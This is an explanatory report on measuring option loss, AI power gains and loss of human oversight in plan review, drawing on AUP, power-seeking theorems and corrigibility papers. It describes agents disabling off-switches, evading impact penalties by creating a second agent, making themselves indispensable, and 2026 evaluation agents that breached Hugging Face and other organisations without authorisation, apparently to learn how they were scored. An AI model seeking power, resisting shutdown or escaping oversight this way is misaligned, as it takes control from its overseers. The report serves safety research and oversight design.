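Anyone who accepts all three rules has to rank sets by the number of options they contain. Suppose one traveller can only take a blue train and another can only drive. They are equally free by the first rule. If both can now also take a red train, they are still equally free by the third rule, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of train. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle naive.

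One improvement on counting options is to count groups of similar options. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) gives an example with two countries. One has four similar parties on the right and one in the centre, and the other has four similar parties on the left and one in the centre. A new left-wing party then forms in each, so both go from five parties to six. But if we sort the parties into the smallest possible number of groups whose members are all similar to each other, the first country goes from two groups to three, while the second stays at two.

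This rule treats any two options as either similar or not. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Nehring and Puppe allow for degrees of similarity. They give a weight to each attribute that makes options worth having, then add up the weights of the attributes that at least one option has. Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. In an example from their later handbook chapter, *Diversity*, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so the value of having both is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "being a mammal".

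Suppose a city has 20 wells and a reservoir. The wells all work in a drought, and this shared feature has a weight of 50. Each well also serves its own street, and each of these 20 features has a weight of 1. The reservoir works without electricity, a feature with a weight of 30. The total weight is 50 + 20 + 30 = 100.

| Plan | Sources lost | Diversity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Close 19 wells | 19 of 21 | 19 |
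| Close the reservoir | 1 of 21 | 30 |
| Close all 20 wells | 20 of 21 | 70 |

Closing 19 wells is far worse than closing the reservoir if every option counts equally, but closing the reservoir is worse if the options are weighted. Each of the first 19 wells closed counts as a loss of 1 to the city, but the twentieth counts as a loss of 51, because it is the last source that works in a drought. An option adds little while others nearly identical to it remain.

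The weights are hard to choose because 21 options have about two million possible attributes, one for each group of options that might have something in common. Nehring and Puppe show that comparing options in pairs is enough in some cases, such as when the attributes form a hierarchy like the classification of animals. Even then, people have to judge what matters. A set of options can also become more diverse without getting better, as when a city adds a poisoned well to its water supply.

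Whichever method reviewers use, they should check which options a plan removes as well as the net change in the number of options. Krakovna and colleagues criticize empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, because it may stay the same when an agent breaks one thing and makes another available. A plan that closed a hospital and opened a casino could also leave the number of options unchanged.

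### When waiting closes options

Waiting can destroy options too. If the tank study took so long that there was a 30 per cent chance the microbe plan would no longer be possible, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 60 − 10 = 32. Waiting would still be better than approving now, unless that chance were above about 63 per cent.

Doing nothing is sometimes harder to reverse than acting. An engineer may want another month to survey a cracked dam, but the dam could fail in that month, and a bad repair is easier to fix than a flooded town. The OECD points out that both the damage a policy prevents and the costs it imposes can be irreversible. For example, the owner of a fishing boat may find no other use for it. A reviewer should therefore ask what would become impossible if they approved the plan today, and what would if they didn't.

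This is a good objection, but it is easy to abuse. A planner could make almost any plan seem urgent by claiming that the opportunity is about to disappear, so the reviewer needs someone other than the planner to estimate what would be lost by waiting.

### Whose options?

Like reachability, which Naiff and Goel call an indexical measure, the future-tasks bonus depends on what the agent itself can attain. An agent could lock a vase in a cupboard that only it could open. It would still receive the full bonus because it could complete every later task involving the vase, even though the vase's owner could no longer use it.

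Suppose a plan gives one company control of the city's 20 wells and its reservoir. All 21 sources still work, so the diversity of the water supply stays at 100. But if residents need the company's agreement to use them, the diversity of what residents can do for themselves falls from 100 to zero. The company may never refuse, and the water may become cheaper, but if it did refuse, residents could no longer turn to another source.

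A reviewer can address this by calculating each group's options separately, assuming the operator won't help. They should then look at the group that loses the most, because a gain for the operator doesn't restore anyone else's options. This takes more work than calculating a single total, and someone still has to decide which groups to include.

### When to count option value separately

Some measures of lost options duplicate measures of irreversibility. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the future-tasks and relative-reachability measures give an agent the same incentives when chance plays no part. If a task has a value of 0.8 by default and 0.5 after a plan, the relative-reachability penalty is 0.3, and the future-tasks value also falls by 0.3. A reviewer who tracked both would count one loss twice, and the plan would seem to have failed two independent tests. It is better to weight the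 lost options by their diversity, calculate them for each group, and record them once, under irreversibility.

Unlike irreversibility, quasi-option value depends on what people could learn. It can change the verdict on a plan only if someone will learn something relevant in time, that information could change the decision, and its value exceeds the loss from waiting. The four plans below are equally irreversible. Each has a 60 per cent chance of the good outcome, and waiting shows which outcome would occur.

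| Good outcome | Bad outcome | Cost of waiting | Approve now | Wait and learn | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −120 | 10 | 12 | 50 | Wait |
| +100 | +20 | 10 | 68 | 58 | Approve now |
| +100 | −120 | 55 | 12 | 5 | Approve now |
| +100 | −300 | 10 | −60 | 50 | Wait |

The second plan might be to eradicate a disease. Eradication is permanent, but people would want it in either case, so further study only delays the benefit. A reviewer who considered only the averages would permanently reject the fourth plan, which has a 60 per cent chance of being very useful. These comparisons assume that the reviewer is willing to weigh the bad outcome against the good one. If the bad outcome could kill a million people, a veto threshold may rule out approval today whatever the averages are.

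The reviewer also shouldn't count the 38 as harm caused by the microbe. It is the difference between approving the microbe today, which has an expected value of 12, and waiting for the study before deciding, which is worth 50. A reviewer who subtracted 38 from 12 would get −26 and might reject the plan outright instead of waiting for the study.

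## How can a reviewer measure a gain in resources or access?

Suppose a plan to repair a city's pumps gives an AI agent the administrator password to the whole water system. Relative reachability would give this step a penalty of zero, and the future-tasks bonus wouldn't fall. Both measure only what an agent can no longer do, and this agent can still do everything it could do before.

A gain in power can also make later damage look smaller. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent can do drastic things and still be able to achieve its goals, because it has so many actions to choose from. Suppose a plan demolishes a bridge that would normally take 36 months to rebuild. With γ at 0.95 per month, the reachability of the bridge falls from 1 to 0.16. If the agent first gains control of enough construction companies to rebuild the bridge in 2 months, reachability falls only to 0.90.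 The measured loss is then 0.10 instead of 0.84, even though the bridge is still gone and the agent now controls the construction companies too.

### Counting gains as well as losses

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that counts both. They called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Attainable utility is another name for the value of a state for a goal. The designer picks several auxiliary goals, which are separate from the agent's task, and calculates

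penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing).

Qᵢ(action) is how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if it did nothing now. The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall of the same size count equally.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing.

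| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | AUP penalty | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain administrator access | 18 | 17 | 10 | (8 + 7 + 0) ÷ 30 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Break some equipment | 10 | 6 | 10 | (0 + 4 + 0) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.13 | 0.13 |

The agent then maximises its reward for the task minus λ times the penalty. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Turner and his co-authors loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the reward.

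An agent should be penalised for becoming more capable, even though it could then do its job better, because people must remain able to correct it. Relative reachability, for example, failed the off-switch test because it did not penalise gains in capability.

The penalty doesn't show whether the values rose or fell. An action that lowered the values for goals A and B by 8 and 7 would also score 0.5. A reviewer should therefore record gains and losses separately, and count the losses under irreversibility.

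Timing can also hide a gain. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured gain is only 1 point, even though an agent that never touched the switch would soon be off for good. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing simulated futures, as Krakovna and colleagues do for delayed effects. A reviewer should make the same comparison when a plan involves taking a password, because taking it today will look harmless if the baseline lets the planner take it tomorrow.

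### What the experiments found

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" (2019) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds. Depending on the world, the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome in each world.

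| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in whether they count gains, and their results differ only in the off-switch world. In that world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without simulating the future, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, but at those values it also never finished its task in the other worlds that had a goal square.

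Five random auxiliary goals were enough in these tests. The researchers think this is because an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with its ability to achieve others. For example, wrecking a machine interferes with every goal that involves it. They also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains. The results therefore support counting gains, but they do not show that this formula is better than others that count them.

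Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. Their single auxiliary goal came from a small neural network that compressed whatever the agent saw into one number, so the goal had no meaning that a person would recognise.

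| Task | Disturbance, compared with an agent that had no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Under a simpler penalty, for any change from the starting state, the agent caused less disturbance in the second and third tasks but usually earned no reward in the fourth. With a large enough λ, the AUP agent stopped moving.

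These are good results for such a crude auxiliary goal, but they only cover damage to bystanders. Nobody measured whether the SafeLife agents gained power. Among these experiments, the evidence that AUP discourages gains in power comes mainly from one off-switch in a tiny world, where the agent had a perfect model of what would happen next.

### What counts as power

A definition of power should give the same verdict whatever the agent happens to want. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that researchers usually cite in its 2021 version, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They average over many goals:

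power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s, goal) − R(s, goal)].

V is the value of state s for a goal. The formula subtracts R, the reward for starting in s, because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale however far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 0.5, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 0.67, because the higher of two such random rewards averages two-thirds. With n states to choose from, its power is n ÷ (n + 1), or 0.9 for nine states and 0.99 for 99. Going from one state to two therefore adds 0.17, but going from 9 to 99 adds only 0.09. A reviewer using this scale would barely be able to distinguish a large gain from an enormous one.

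The theorems in the paper are about which actions are best for most goals. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to two rooms, and the agent will stay forever in whichever room it chooses. The rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. The best room is behind the first door in two of the six possible orders and behind the second door in four, so the second door is the better choice for two-thirds of these goals. In their proof, Turner and colleagues likewise take any goal, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and show that at least as many of the resulting goals favour the action that leads to more options.

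An agent that is switched off stays off, while one that is still running can reach many different states. If the agent cares about its average reward over the long run, most goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends in one final state if the player dies, but a living player can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is better for most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's usual score.

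These theorems assume an agent that always acts optimally, in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe completely. The world must also be symmetric in a way that makes the larger set of options include a copy of the smaller one. "Most goals" counts every shuffled version of a goal equally, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling them. The paper includes an example of a world in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. A 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxes the assumption of optimal behaviour. It finds the same tendency in many kinds of decision-maker, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect what they do.

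The theorems also don't prove that an agent will take power from people. Turner and his co-authors only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much we can learn from such theorems about the chance that AI will soon threaten human existence. A plan reviewer can avoid much of this dispute, because the theorems are meant to predict whether an agent will seek power, and a reviewer can look at the plan to see what power it would provide.

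### Do catastrophes usually involve a gain in power?

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* states the claim that matters more to a reviewer: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An unaligned goal is roughly one whose best policies don't do what people want. The post allows for exceptions. A goal best achieved by doing nothing may be useless, but it isn't catastrophic. An agent that valued hurting people for its own sake would cause a catastrophe even without an incentive to seek power.

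A sentence on the forum page *Human values are complicated and fragile* seems to claim that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe. One reader objected to the wording and said it was meant to claim only that when a goal that isn't evil does lead to catastrophe, the reason is power-seeking. A reviewer needs this narrower claim, which is still a conjecture, because it implies that a measure of power would catch most catastrophic plans.

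Most plans that provide power may be harmless, even if most catastrophic plans provide it too. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, and that 95 per cent of catastrophic plans and 10 per cent of harmless plans involve a large gain in power. A plan with a large gain then has about a 1 in 106 chance of being catastrophic, compared with about 1 in 18,000 for a plan without one. A large gain is therefore a very good reason to look more closely at a plan, but if a reviewer vetoed every plan with one, more than 99 per cent of the vetoed plans would be harmless.

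### Problems with attainable utility

The result depends on which goals the designer chooses. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP still needs someone to specify which goals the agent might have later. If all three goals in the earlier example concerned water pressure, a plan that gave the agent access to the city's bank accounts might score zero. Random goals worked in a gridworld, but it is hard to say what a random goal would be for a city.

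A long list of goals can also dilute the penalty. Suppose the designer adds 27 goals, each worth 10, that administrator access doesn't affect. The penalty for gaining access falls from 0.5 to 15 ÷ 300, or 0.05, although the agent has gained as much as before. A reviewer should therefore look at the largest change in any one goal, which is still 80 per cent. It would also help to choose goals that would be dangerous if an agent pursued them, such as taking money from the city's accounts or keeping the operators locked out.

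The measure also covers only what one agent can do. Stuart Armstrong, in an argument that Naiff and Goel summarise, showed that an agent can get around a penalty on its own power by creating a second agent. Suppose the planner sets up a contractor agent that can achieve the three goals at 18, 17 and 10, while the planner's own values stay at 10. The planner's penalty is zero. This works only if the planner doesn't control the second agent when it starts to act, since otherwise the second agent's abilities would count as the planner's own. Creating the second agent must also not itself raise the penalty. Naiff and Goel think these restrictions are too loose to stop the planner from gaining power.

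A measure of losses doesn't have this weakness, because a second agent can't restore an ability the first has lost. Naiff and Goel add that persuading a person to act would work as well as building a second agent.

One way to avoid the problem is to describe the world without reference to any particular agent. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined asking an AI billions of questions about facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising it if the answers differed from the baseline, no matter who had caused the changes. A plan reviewer can't ask billions of questions, but could ask a few about money, access and computing power, wherever they end up.

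Some legitimate plans require more resources or access. An agent can't repair a pump that it has no permission to control, and a plan to build a hospital needs a large budget. AUP penalizes administrator access equally whether or not the task requires it. A designer can lower the penalty weight λ until useful plans pass, but this also reduces the penalty for every unnecessary gain. It is better to compare each gain with what the task needs.

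### Scoring power in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) measures power more directly. It consists of text-based games in which an agent reads a scene and chooses what to do next. Labels on each scene record how much power the agent has and whether its choices are unethical.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives the formula for the power score:

power = average over playthroughs of (watts + money + wellbeing + influence).

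Watts are a unit of physical power. The benchmark adds up each quantity over all the scenes in a playthrough, then averages the totals across playthroughs. For example, if an agent scores 2, 5, 1 and 4 in one playthrough and 0, 3, 2 and 1 in another, its power is (12 + 6) ÷ 2 = 9.

The benchmark covers several kinds of power, including influence over people, which a count of passwords would leave out. But it adds them together, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. An agent that bribed a mayor, spending 10 points of money to gain 10 points of influence, would have the same score as before. The formula also doesn't account for what the agent's task required.

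Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used the games to test a method based on AUP. They replaced the auxiliary goals with smaller AI models, called overseers, that scored each possible action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. This method is much easier than AUP to apply to a real plan, because nobody has to work out the best way to pursue each goal.

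The method also adjusts λ as it goes along:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of violations that people will accept and η sets how quickly λ changes. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09, and each safe action lowers it by 0.01. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the action with the fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |
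| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Weaker models could therefore restrain a stronger one, with no clear loss of reward at the loosest target. But the violations were avoidable ethical ones such as deception and theft. The five overseers looked for harm, dishonesty, unfairness, breaches of trust and threats to people's autonomy, and none was assigned to track the agent's power. Overman and Bayati also accept that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious after a violation, which is too late if the first violation is catastrophic.

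### A ledger of resources

A reviewer can combine the useful parts of these measures in a ledger with a separate row for each kind of resource. Suppose an AI agent has 60 days to repair ten pumping stations.

| Resource | Without the plan | With the plan | Task needs | Excess | When the gain ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money it can spend | £0 | £400,000 | £250,000 | £150,000 | No date given |
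| Computing power | 1 server | 20 servers | 4 servers | 16 servers | Day 60 |
| Credentials | None | 14 systems | 5 systems | 9 systems | No date given |
| Running copies | 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 | Day 60 |
| Influence over people | None | Directs 60 contractors | 60 contractors | None | Day 60 |

The second and third columns show the gain. The fourth separates what the agent needs from what would merely be convenient. Someone other than the planner should fill it in, perhaps by checking what earlier repairs used or by asking a separate AI system for the workable plan that needs the least resources and access. If the planner estimated its own needs, it could hide any excess by overstating them.

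Expiry dates can matter as much as amounts. Access to 14 systems for a year is 5,110 system-days, but the repair needs only five systems for 60 days, or 300 system-days, so the excess is 4,810. Removing the nine unnecessary systems but keeping the other five for the whole year would reduce the excess to 1,525. Keeping all 14 but giving them up on day 60 would reduce it to 540. A reviewer could reasonably ask for both changes, but here the expiry date removes more of the excess. An expiry date does little to limit access if the agent can renew its own, so someone else has to control renewals.

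The ledger should keep a separate row for each resource, because any rate for converting passwords into pounds would be arbitrary. But a reviewer also has to consider what each resource could be used to obtain. An agent could use money to rent more servers, then use those servers to run more copies of itself. If an agent has a budget of £1,000 and the password to an account containing £2 million, the ledger should show £2 million, because the agent can spend that much.

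Influence is the hardest gain to measure. A reviewer can count the people who take instructions from an agent more easily than the people who would follow its advice. One practical way to estimate influence is to ask how many decisions would change if the agent recommended something else. If the city's engineers always do what the agent suggests, it has influence over the water supply even if it holds no credentials.

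The ledger should cover everyone who gains from the plan, including contractors, other AI agents and the company that runs the planner. This answers Armstrong's objection as far as the reviewer can trace the gains. If the contractor agent receives the passwords, they still appear in the ledger under that agent's name.

### Access in the 2026 incidents

In 2026 AI agents gained access to several computer systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI later paused some of its training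 for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

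These incidents support tracking access separately from harm. Breaking into a company's computers doesn't kill anyone by itself, so a reviewer who tracked only deaths would have had no reason to intervene. Looking for hostile goals would not have been enough either. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Access was useful for that narrow purpose, as the theorems suggest it is for most purposes, but it could also have served a more dangerous one.

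This evidence is limited because it comes from cybersecurity tests, in which agents are more likely to attack computers than they would be while planning a pump repair. The incidents also became public because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often unauthorised access leads to serious harm.

The ledger has a gap, because a plan lists only the access that an agent is supposed to have. Nobody had planned for the agents to enter these organisations, so a reviewer who checked only the plan would have recorded no gain. Someone therefore has to compare the ledger with records of what the agents use, early enough to stop them. They also need to add up those records across all the agents, because 1,200 agents that each seem to have little access can have a great deal together.

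## How can a reviewer measure loss of human oversight?

An engineer who compares the ledger with records of what the agents use can prevent harm only if they notice a discrepancy, understand it and cut off the agents' access in time. A plan can weaken these abilities without killing anyone or giving an agent a new password, for example by moving the pumping records to a system the engineer can't open.

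*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. A reviewer can divide it further into six abilities that a plan might weaken.

| Ability | How a plan could weaken it | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| See what is happening | Agents exchange messages that no person receives | Introduce a harmless fault and time how long people take to notice |
| Understand it | Agents write control software that no engineer has read | Ask an engineer to predict what the system will do next |
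| Refuse the next step | A step goes ahead if nobody replies within ten minutes | Withhold approval and check that nothing happens |
| Stop the system | Agents rent servers that the city doesn't control | Switch the system off and look for copies still running |
| Restore the earlier state | The city scraps its manual valves | Have the staff run the pumps by hand for a day |
| Replace whoever is in charge | Only one company knows how the system works | Ask another company to take over one station |

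The reviewer should score each ability separately, because a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. For example, an engineer's ability to see a fault doesn't make up for being unable to stop the system.

A reviewer can easily overestimate how much people can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people must pick out signs of danger from everything else. They may miss a sign because the display is confusing, or because they are tired, untrained or short of time. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, one person would need almost 1,200 hours to read them, so a complete log would not have let that person see what was happening.

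### Is there enough time to intervene?

A stop button helps only if someone presses it early enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one possible sequence as detect, understand, decide and intervene, and points out that late detection can defeat a safeguard that would otherwise work. If we count understanding as part of the decision, a reviewer can calculate

margin = time until harm − (time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene).

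Human oversight can prevent a harm only if the margin, the time before the harm occurs minus the time people need to stop it, is positive. Suppose an agent opens the wrong valve, and contaminated water will reach people's homes in 3 hours. The engineers take 2 hours to notice, 6 hours to work out what has happened and agree to shut the system down, and 1 hour to do it. They need 9 hours in total, so the margin is −6 hours. The stop button works, but people have been drinking the water for 6 hours by the time it takes effect.

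A faster button would barely help, since the engineers would still need 8 hours even if it worked instantly. If they also decided twice as fast, they would need 5. If the city held treated water in a tank for 12 hours before releasing it, the harm would take 15 hours to occur and the margin would be +6 hours. An automatic sensor could also close the valve before anyone understood the problem, provided that the agent couldn't alter the sensor.

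The reviewer should compare the plan's margin with the baseline. Suppose that engineers on site would currently notice the same mistake, decide what to do and close the valve within 2 hours, which leaves a margin of +1 hour. A plan that moves them to a remote control room, where the margin would be −6 hours, reduces it by 7 hours even though the plan doesn't change the stop button.

Average response times can hide a serious weakness. If the engineers respond in 2 hours nine times out of ten, and take 20 hours the tenth time because it is a holiday, the average is 3.8 hours. For a harm that takes 4 hours, they would be too late one time in ten, even though their average is under 4 hours. It is better to estimate the probability that the engineers respond in time, and to check the worst times separately.

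Decisions also take longer as requests build up. If agents send an engineer 120 requests an hour and each takes 3 minutes to check, the engineer can check only 20 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 800 requests will be waiting, which is 40 hours of work. The engineer will probably start approving requests without reading them.

An intervention that comes too late to prevent the first harm can still prevent later harm. The reviewer could therefore calculate one margin for the first illness and another for the first death.

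### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control for a simple case in which a person can ask an AI system to shut down. They set three conditions:

- obedience: the system, including any agents it has created, always shuts down if the person asks
- vigilance: the person asks whenever they would expect a worse result from letting the system continue
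- caution: the expected result of shutting down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome for the person.

They prove that if all three conditions hold, the person can expect a result of at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the system to stop, and it does. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had shut down, and the caution condition ensures that shutting down is acceptable.

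Without the third condition, a reviewer could miss cases where an AI system makes itself indispensable. Suppose a system takes over a city's pumps and the engineers find other jobs. A year later the system is doing badly, and its value to the city is −50, but switching it off would leave people without water, which has a value of −200. The council is right to leave the system on, and the system would shut down if the council told it to. The city has still lost control, because the takeover left it with no better option than keeping the system.

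Carey and Everitt also consider what happens if people's wishes change. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but still stops exactly when stopping is best for the user. This works until the user simply wants the chatbot to obey. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after any change in people's wishes that left them vigilant, people would still do at least as well as if they shut it down.

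These conditions are hard to verify. Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person, and Carey and Everitt accept that designers who could write that down exactly could build a system to pursue it instead. The proof also requires it to be certain that the person is vigilant. A plan reviewer has to rely on estimates. They can test obedience with a shutdown drill and estimate caution by asking what would happen if the system stopped at each stage of the plan.

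### Ranking oversight above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an AI system five separate scores. In order of priority, it earns them for

1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. making only true statements
4. having little impact, according to a version of attainable utility preservation
5. doing its task.

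The system maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart to protect the priorities. Suppose the weights are 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. If the system acts without approval, its first score falls from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted sum by 28 points. The other four scores can add at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26 points, so waiting for approval gives a higher sum.

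Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, a system making a single decision will always wait for approval, leave the off switch working and tell the truth. A person can still approve a bad action, so this doesn't ensure a good result. Like Carey and Everitt, he has to assume that the person is vigilant to show that people benefit.

For longer tasks, he adds a control meter that runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. Each action raises the meter by an amount designers choose in advance, plus a little random noise. An action is acceptable only if, on average, it would raise the meter no more than doing nothing would. A plan reviewer could use this kind of meter to add up small losses of control, although the reading would depend on the amounts the designers had chosen.

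The guarantees for longer tasks are much weaker. If the system commits no other violation, Nayebi's bound on the meter is

P(meter ever exceeds λ in T steps) ≤ exp(−λ² ÷ 2T).

For a level of 0.9 and a plan of 100 steps, the bound is 99.6 per cent, so it offers almost no protection. The theorem also requires the gaps between the weights to exceed a term that grows with the system's foresight. With five decreasing weights, this is possible only if the system values each step less than a ninth as much as the one before, so the theorem wouldn't cover a system that planned months ahead.

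Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, which is a reason to approve a long plan in stages. These results are all mathematical, and although he suggests ways to estimate the five scores with current language models, he reports no experiments.

### Measuring what people can still do

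Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how well people could achieve a wide range of goals:

a person's power = log₂ Σ P(the person attains the goal)².

The sum covers every goal the person might have, and its base-2 logarithm gives their power in bits. Someone who can choose any of four outcomes with certainty has 2 bits of power. If each choice has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the person has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones.

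To combine power across people, Heitzig and Potham add up 2^(−power) for each person, so a lower total is better. They then combine the totals over time, with less weight on the distant future. If two residents have 1 bit each, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Reducing one of them to 0 bits raises the total above 1, however much the other gains. By this measure, giving one resident more power therefore can't justify taking away the other's last choice.

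But gains by two other people can be enough to outweigh one person's loss. Three residents with 1 bit each have a total of 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), shows how to strengthen the protection by multiplying everyone's power by a larger number before combining it. To protect one resident's last choice against gains by a million others, that number would have to be about 20 instead of 1.

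The original measure was tested in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI system can learn to help someone without knowing what they want, but a test with one person and one door can't show how the measure would work in a city. The method also needs an accurate model of the world and of how people would behave given each goal they might have.

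Human power is not the same as oversight. Heitzig and Potham analyzed an AI system with a pause button and a destroy button. They found that the system would generally let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also disable the pause button if it estimated that its help was valuable enough.

This happens because the measure counts what people can do with the AI system's help. Suppose residents can reliably reach 8 goals today, which gives them 3 bits of power. After a plan, they can reach 16 goals (4 bits) with the system running but only 2 (1 bit) without it. A reviewer should calculate both figures. Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against people.

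They also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that human power must not fall below its starting level. This suits plan review better than maximising the measure, but they warn that sometimes no option may satisfy the constraint.

### Approval without influence

A plan can keep a person's approval at every stage and still reduce what the person decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the user's role.

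| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the long-term plan and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning, edits the agent's work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan, pauses it and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves problems and signs off on important actions |
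| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The same agent could work at any of these levels, since autonomy depends both on what the agent can do and on how designers set it up. In one example, the agent has to write a report. At level 3, it may ask the user what the report needs to do. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The user can reject that format and choose an alternative, but the agent has chosen the alternatives too.

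The number of decisions that depend on what people want is a better measure of their influence than the number they approve. Suppose a repair plan involves 40 important decisions. At level 3, engineers shape 15 of them through their comments. At level 4, they approve 30, but only 3 would have turned out differently if the engineers had wanted something else. A reviewer who counts approvals could miss this loss of influence, or even mistake it for an improvement.

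Approval also means little if people don't look at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably safe. But 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

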